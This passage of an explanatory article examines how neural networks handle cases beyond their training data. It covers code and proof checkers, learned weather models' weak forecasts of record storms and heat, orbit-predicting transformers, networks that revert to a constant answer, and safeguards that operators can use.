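The program is the same for 3 disks and for 20, so a model that writes it doesn't have to produce a longer answer for a larger puzzle. The interpreter that runs the program then applies the rule exactly at every step, limited only by time and memory. With 64 disks, a computer that prints a billion moves per second would take about 585 years to finish.

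Writing code moves the extrapolation out of the network. The network writes a program of familiar length, which probably resembles many in its training data, and the interpreter does the part that depends on n, the number of disks. The success rate then no longer falls with every extra move.

The remaining errors are different. The model may write the wrong program. For instance, the standard program gives wrong answers for the shuffled labels that Raju and Netrapalli used, unless the model also translates the labels. The model may also write out the moves itself instead of running the program, or miscopy the program's result, as Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally did when adding long numbers.

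A wrong program is often easier to detect than a single wrong move in a long list, because the program tends to fail on small cases too. If the last line of the program above has source and spare in the wrong order, the program already fails with two disks. But testing small cases does not help if the model bases both the program and the tests on the same wrong interpretation of the task.

An exact checker can also make a fallible model more useful. If the checker catches every wrong step and the model can try again, a 1% error rate adds only about 1% to the number of attempts, even over a million steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simulator that checks only the rules is not enough, because it accepts legal moves that lead away from the solution. A proof checker similarly accepts valid steps that don't help prove the theorem, but it never accepts a complete proof that contains an invalid step.

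The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much such a system can do. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's November 2026 article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the same month.

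No proof of the hypothesis existed before, so Claude cannot have copied one from its training data. A system built on a trained network can therefore reach results well beyond the examples it learned from. But Alpöge guided the approach and the checker would have rejected any invalid step, so the result does not show that the network can carry out millions of steps without an error. The checker also cannot verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people still have to read it.

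## Severe storms and planetary orbits: prediction outside the record

Nobody can check a weather forecast until the weather arrives, whereas a proof checker can reject a wrong step immediately. Forecasters also care most about storms and heatwaves stronger than any on record, so they need models that can extrapolate to greater magnitudes.

### Learned and physical weather models

A physical weather model solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move around the globe. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network M, which researchers fit to past weather so that

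x(t + 6 hours) ≈ M(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t. The network then receives its own output as the next input, so 20 runs give a five-day forecast. Learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical ones, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

Learned weather models still depend on physical ones. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, and their forecasts usually start from a physical system's estimate of the current weather. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore concludes that AI shifts the need for physical modelling without removing it.

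### Removing the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues tested whether a learned model can forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and on four further training sets, each with different samples removed. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, where lower pressure means a stronger storm. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa).

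| Removed from training | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, slightly too weak |
| A random 25% of samples, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% | Far too weak |
| The same, but only in the western Pacific | Clearly better there than with all strong storms removed |
| The same, but only in the North Atlantic | Clearly better there than with all strong storms removed |

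The 988 hPa limit removes roughly Category 3 to 5 storms. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model on each training set and ran each copy from 51 slightly different versions of the initial weather.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all 255 forecasts from the model trained on the full training set showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the model trained without strong storms showed the hurricane weakening at first, then strengthening very slowly, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. An emergency manager relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

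The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the model strengthened the storm until about that pressure and then almost stopped. When a forecast started a day after the crossing, the model weakened the storm towards the strengths in its training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

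The training data without strong tropical storms still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, from storms at higher latitudes. These examples did not help, probably because storms at higher latitudes work differently. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and their winds rise steeply as the pressure falls, whereas low pressure at higher latitudes often comes with weak winds.

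Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The western Pacific is the harder test, because excluding its strong storms removes about half of the strong cyclones in the data, compared with 9% for the North Atlantic. The model trained without them still did about as well as the full model on 3 of the 13 test storms there. A storm can therefore be unprecedented for its region and still lie within the network's effective training range, because the training data include strong storms from elsewhere.

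Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way because those models learn in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet, and only on cyclones.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European weather centre ECMWF. It defines a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring places and times counted separately.

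Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and all three learned models beat it on wind. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES was better at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The learned models predicted too few records, and they forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft cap near its old record. If the cap were exact, a model's forecast would be at least 5°C too low when a heat record was broken by 5°C.

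Zhang and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a problem with extrapolation. Another possible cause is that these learned models train on squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one possible course of the weather.

Suppose, for example, that a physical forecast and the real temperature vary equally around the normal value, with a correlation of 0.9. Multiplying the forecast's departure from normal by 0.9 lowers its mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.19 of the temperature's variance. But when the real temperature is 4 standard deviations above normal, the original forecast averages 3.6 and the reduced one 3.24. The reduced forecast is more accurate overall but less accurate on extremes, and its average error grows as the temperature gets further from normal, although it contains the same information as the original.

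The operational version of GraphCast supports this explanation. It was less accurate than HRES on the records of 2020, the test year. A failure to extrapolate is unlikely to be the reason, because its developers had fine-tuned it on data from 2016 to 2021, which include that year.

The gap probably has more than one cause, because two other results do not fit the simple example. In that example, the gap shrinks as forecasts become more accurate, so it should be smallest at short lead times, but Zhang and colleagues found it largest there. They also compared the models on occasions when both had forecast a record. This test should favour the reduced forecast, but HRES again performed better.

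### Replies with probabilistic models

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts from which users can estimate probabilities. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. They also included a version of the physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction fitted to its errors in 2018 and 2019.

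They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The table gives the improvement three days ahead and the share of heat records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble at lead times of up to five days.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score on heat records | Records hotter than every forecast |
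|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than all 50 physical forecasts made 12 and 36 hours ahead, while the learned models still gave substantial probability to values near it. But the correction also removed most of the physical ensemble's complete misses. Many of those misses therefore came from too narrow a spread, which is fairly easy to fix.

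The ranking depends partly on which data are used to score the forecasts. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models did clearly better when scored against the operational analysis, while the results against ERA5 were mixed. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but missed about half of the station records completely, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. The comparison covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say that it does not rule out limits to extrapolation.

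Deterministic learned models, which give a single forecast, also look better under a fairer score. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) evaluates the information in a forecast instead of its raw value, and finds that the learned models have more potential accuracy on record-breaking events than the physical ones.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. The two operational models improved on the physical ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings, because strong storms had not been removed from these models' training data.

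Learned weather models have had mixed results on individual extreme events. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar events had occurred elsewhere. In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues said that learned models had also forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well, but had done worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Storms can also be unusual in their tracks. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physical models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

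Most local heat records are well within the range of temperatures seen elsewhere on Earth, so a network can learn about them from hotter places. In the experiment with all strong storms removed, the network had no comparable cyclones from other regions to learn from. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, and it suggests that good results on local records are weak evidence of how well a network would predict a storm stronger than any in the world's records.

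### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

With the weather, it is hard to tell whether a network has learned the underlying physics. Planetary orbits are simpler, because one short law determines them:

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. To examine what it had learned, they used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalizes from a small amount of new data.

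1. They chose a description of the system's state, in this case the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They generated 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of that state.
3. They fine-tuned the transformer on each dataset and recorded its predictions for other orbits.
4. They checked whether orbits in similar states received similar predictions, and orbits in different states different ones.

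The transformer often failed this check in both directions. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict forces, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), the force does not depend on distance. When a model received the true state as its input, the search found Newton's law every time.

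Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. In their replication, they left the transformer's weights unchanged and trained only a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal activity. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of one mass, which may have led the transformer to lose information about other systems.

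The objection weakens the claim that the transformer contained nothing like Newton's law, but it does not show that the transformer used the law. The readings were still off by 24.5% on average. An accurate network also has to contain some information about the force. For short time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

so anyone who can predict the next position can work out the acceleration. Vafa and colleagues also point out that when several quantities can be read from a network's activity, reading them does not reveal which ones it uses.

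Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the design of Vafa and colleagues' transformer. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors.

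The number of past positions available to these networks strongly affected what could be read from their activity. With 100 positions, the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse were easy to read (R² about 0.998), and the forces less so (about 0.9). With only two positions, the forces could be read almost perfectly (0.999), and the ellipse less well. The network with 100 positions resembles Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while the one with two resembles Newton's explanation of them through forces.

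The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have meant choosing the one that fits an ellipse. If another star passes close by, an ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions no longer predicts its path, but the law of gravity still applies. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would extrapolate better, but they did not test this.

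### Reverting to a constant

Far from the training data, a network may give much the same answer to everything. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this in networks for images and text on eight datasets. As they made the inputs less familiar, for instance by adding noise to photographs, the predictions moved towards the best constant answer, meaning the single answer c that minimises the training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

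c = the value that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(c, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are the N correct training answers and L is the loss. With squared error, c is the average training answer. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is the share of each class in the training data.

Their explanation is that each layer's weights respond mainly to patterns common in training, so the signal from an unfamiliar input fades as it passes through the layers. On this account, the output then depends mainly on the constants added at each layer, which in trained networks happen to produce something close to c.

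The pattern has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network. It does not contradict the theory that ReLU networks continue in straight lines, because that theory concerns inputs of growing magnitude. In the simplified networks without added constants that Kang and colleagues analyse, multiplying the input by ten also multiplies the output by ten. There is therefore no reason to expect a constant answer when an input is unfamiliar only because its numbers are large.

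A designer can choose the loss so that the constant answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is worse than 0, so a network that has reverted to the constant declines. The networks declined more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never declined, even when they had the option. Both did about equally well on familiar images, but the networks trained to predict rewards got higher rewards on unfamiliar ones.

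An operator can use the same calculation before deployment to work out when the default would be dangerous. Suppose a storm warning always incurs a loss of 1, and a severe storm without a warning incurs a loss of 100. If 2% of the training cases are severe storms, never warning gives an average loss of 2 and always warning gives 1, so the best constant answer is to warn. If only 0.5% are severe, never warning gives an average loss of 0.5, and the network would revert to giving no warning.

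The cyclone model trained without strong storms also forecast storms like those in its training data. Its forecasts stayed near the strongest of those storms rather than reverting to the average, so the mechanism may be different.

### Safeguards for operators

Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare cases. If a model is typically off by 1°C on 99.9% of days and by 5°C on the rest, its root-mean-square error is 1.01°C. In the cyclone experiment, the model trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of the strongest storms, so a forecaster could not have detected the problem from these scores.

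A more revealing test is to withhold the strongest cases from training and then test on them, as Sun and colleagues did. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out that a random split into training and test data does not do this, because both parts can contain equally extreme storms. The test takes a lot of computation, since each of the 25 models took about a week on four specialised processors. The result applies to the withheld range, not to cases beyond the full data.

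Operators could also set an alarm for inputs outside the training range. In the cyclone experiment, a check on tropical pressure would have caught forecasts that started from a storm already below 988 hPa. A check on pressure anywhere in the world would have missed them, because the training data included storms at higher latitudes with similar pressures. No simple range check on the input would have caught forecasts that started a day earlier, because the storm had not yet intensified beyond the training range.

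Checking whether several copies of a model agree is not a much better way to detect a bad forecast. Five separately trained copies all wrongly forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken at first.

Physical constraints are often suggested as a way to improve extrapolation, but there is little evidence so far that they help with extreme weather. Building known operations into a network worked for shortest paths, where the designers knew exactly which operation was missing. In a cyclone, the inward push of pressure should balance the outward effects of the rotating wind. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, to a similar degree whether or not the training data included strong storms. Since the version trained with strong storms still forecast them fairly well, enforcing the balance might not have fixed the forecasts of the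 version trained without them.

Hybrid models such as NeuralGCM combine equations for the atmosphere's motion with learned components. They could plausibly extrapolate better, but Sun and colleagues warn against assuming this without a test. Wessel and colleagues could not include NeuralGCM in their main comparison because it does not forecast temperature near the ground.

Training on more extreme storms has better support, because FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms much better when its training set contained strong storms. But examples stronger than anything on record are hard to find. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made some by adjusting the starting conditions of real hurricanes in a weather model. Small changes made the simulated Hurricane Fiona of 2022 turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They suggest using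 such storms as training data, though this would still require checking that the storms are realistic.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running physical and learned models in parallel. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke calls physical models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. That is too strong for heat, since Wessel and colleagues found that the uncorrected physical ensemble missed far more records. The case for a physical model is much stronger for cyclones beyond the training range.

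Running both models helps only if the operator decides in advance what to do when they disagree. Averaging the forecasts can hide the danger. If the physical model forecasts a central pressure of 960 hPa and the learned one 985, the average is 972.5, too high to count as Category 5 under the 970 hPa limit that Sun and colleagues used. An operator who wants to avoid missing severe storms should treat disagreement as a reason to prepare for the stronger forecast, and accept more false alarms.
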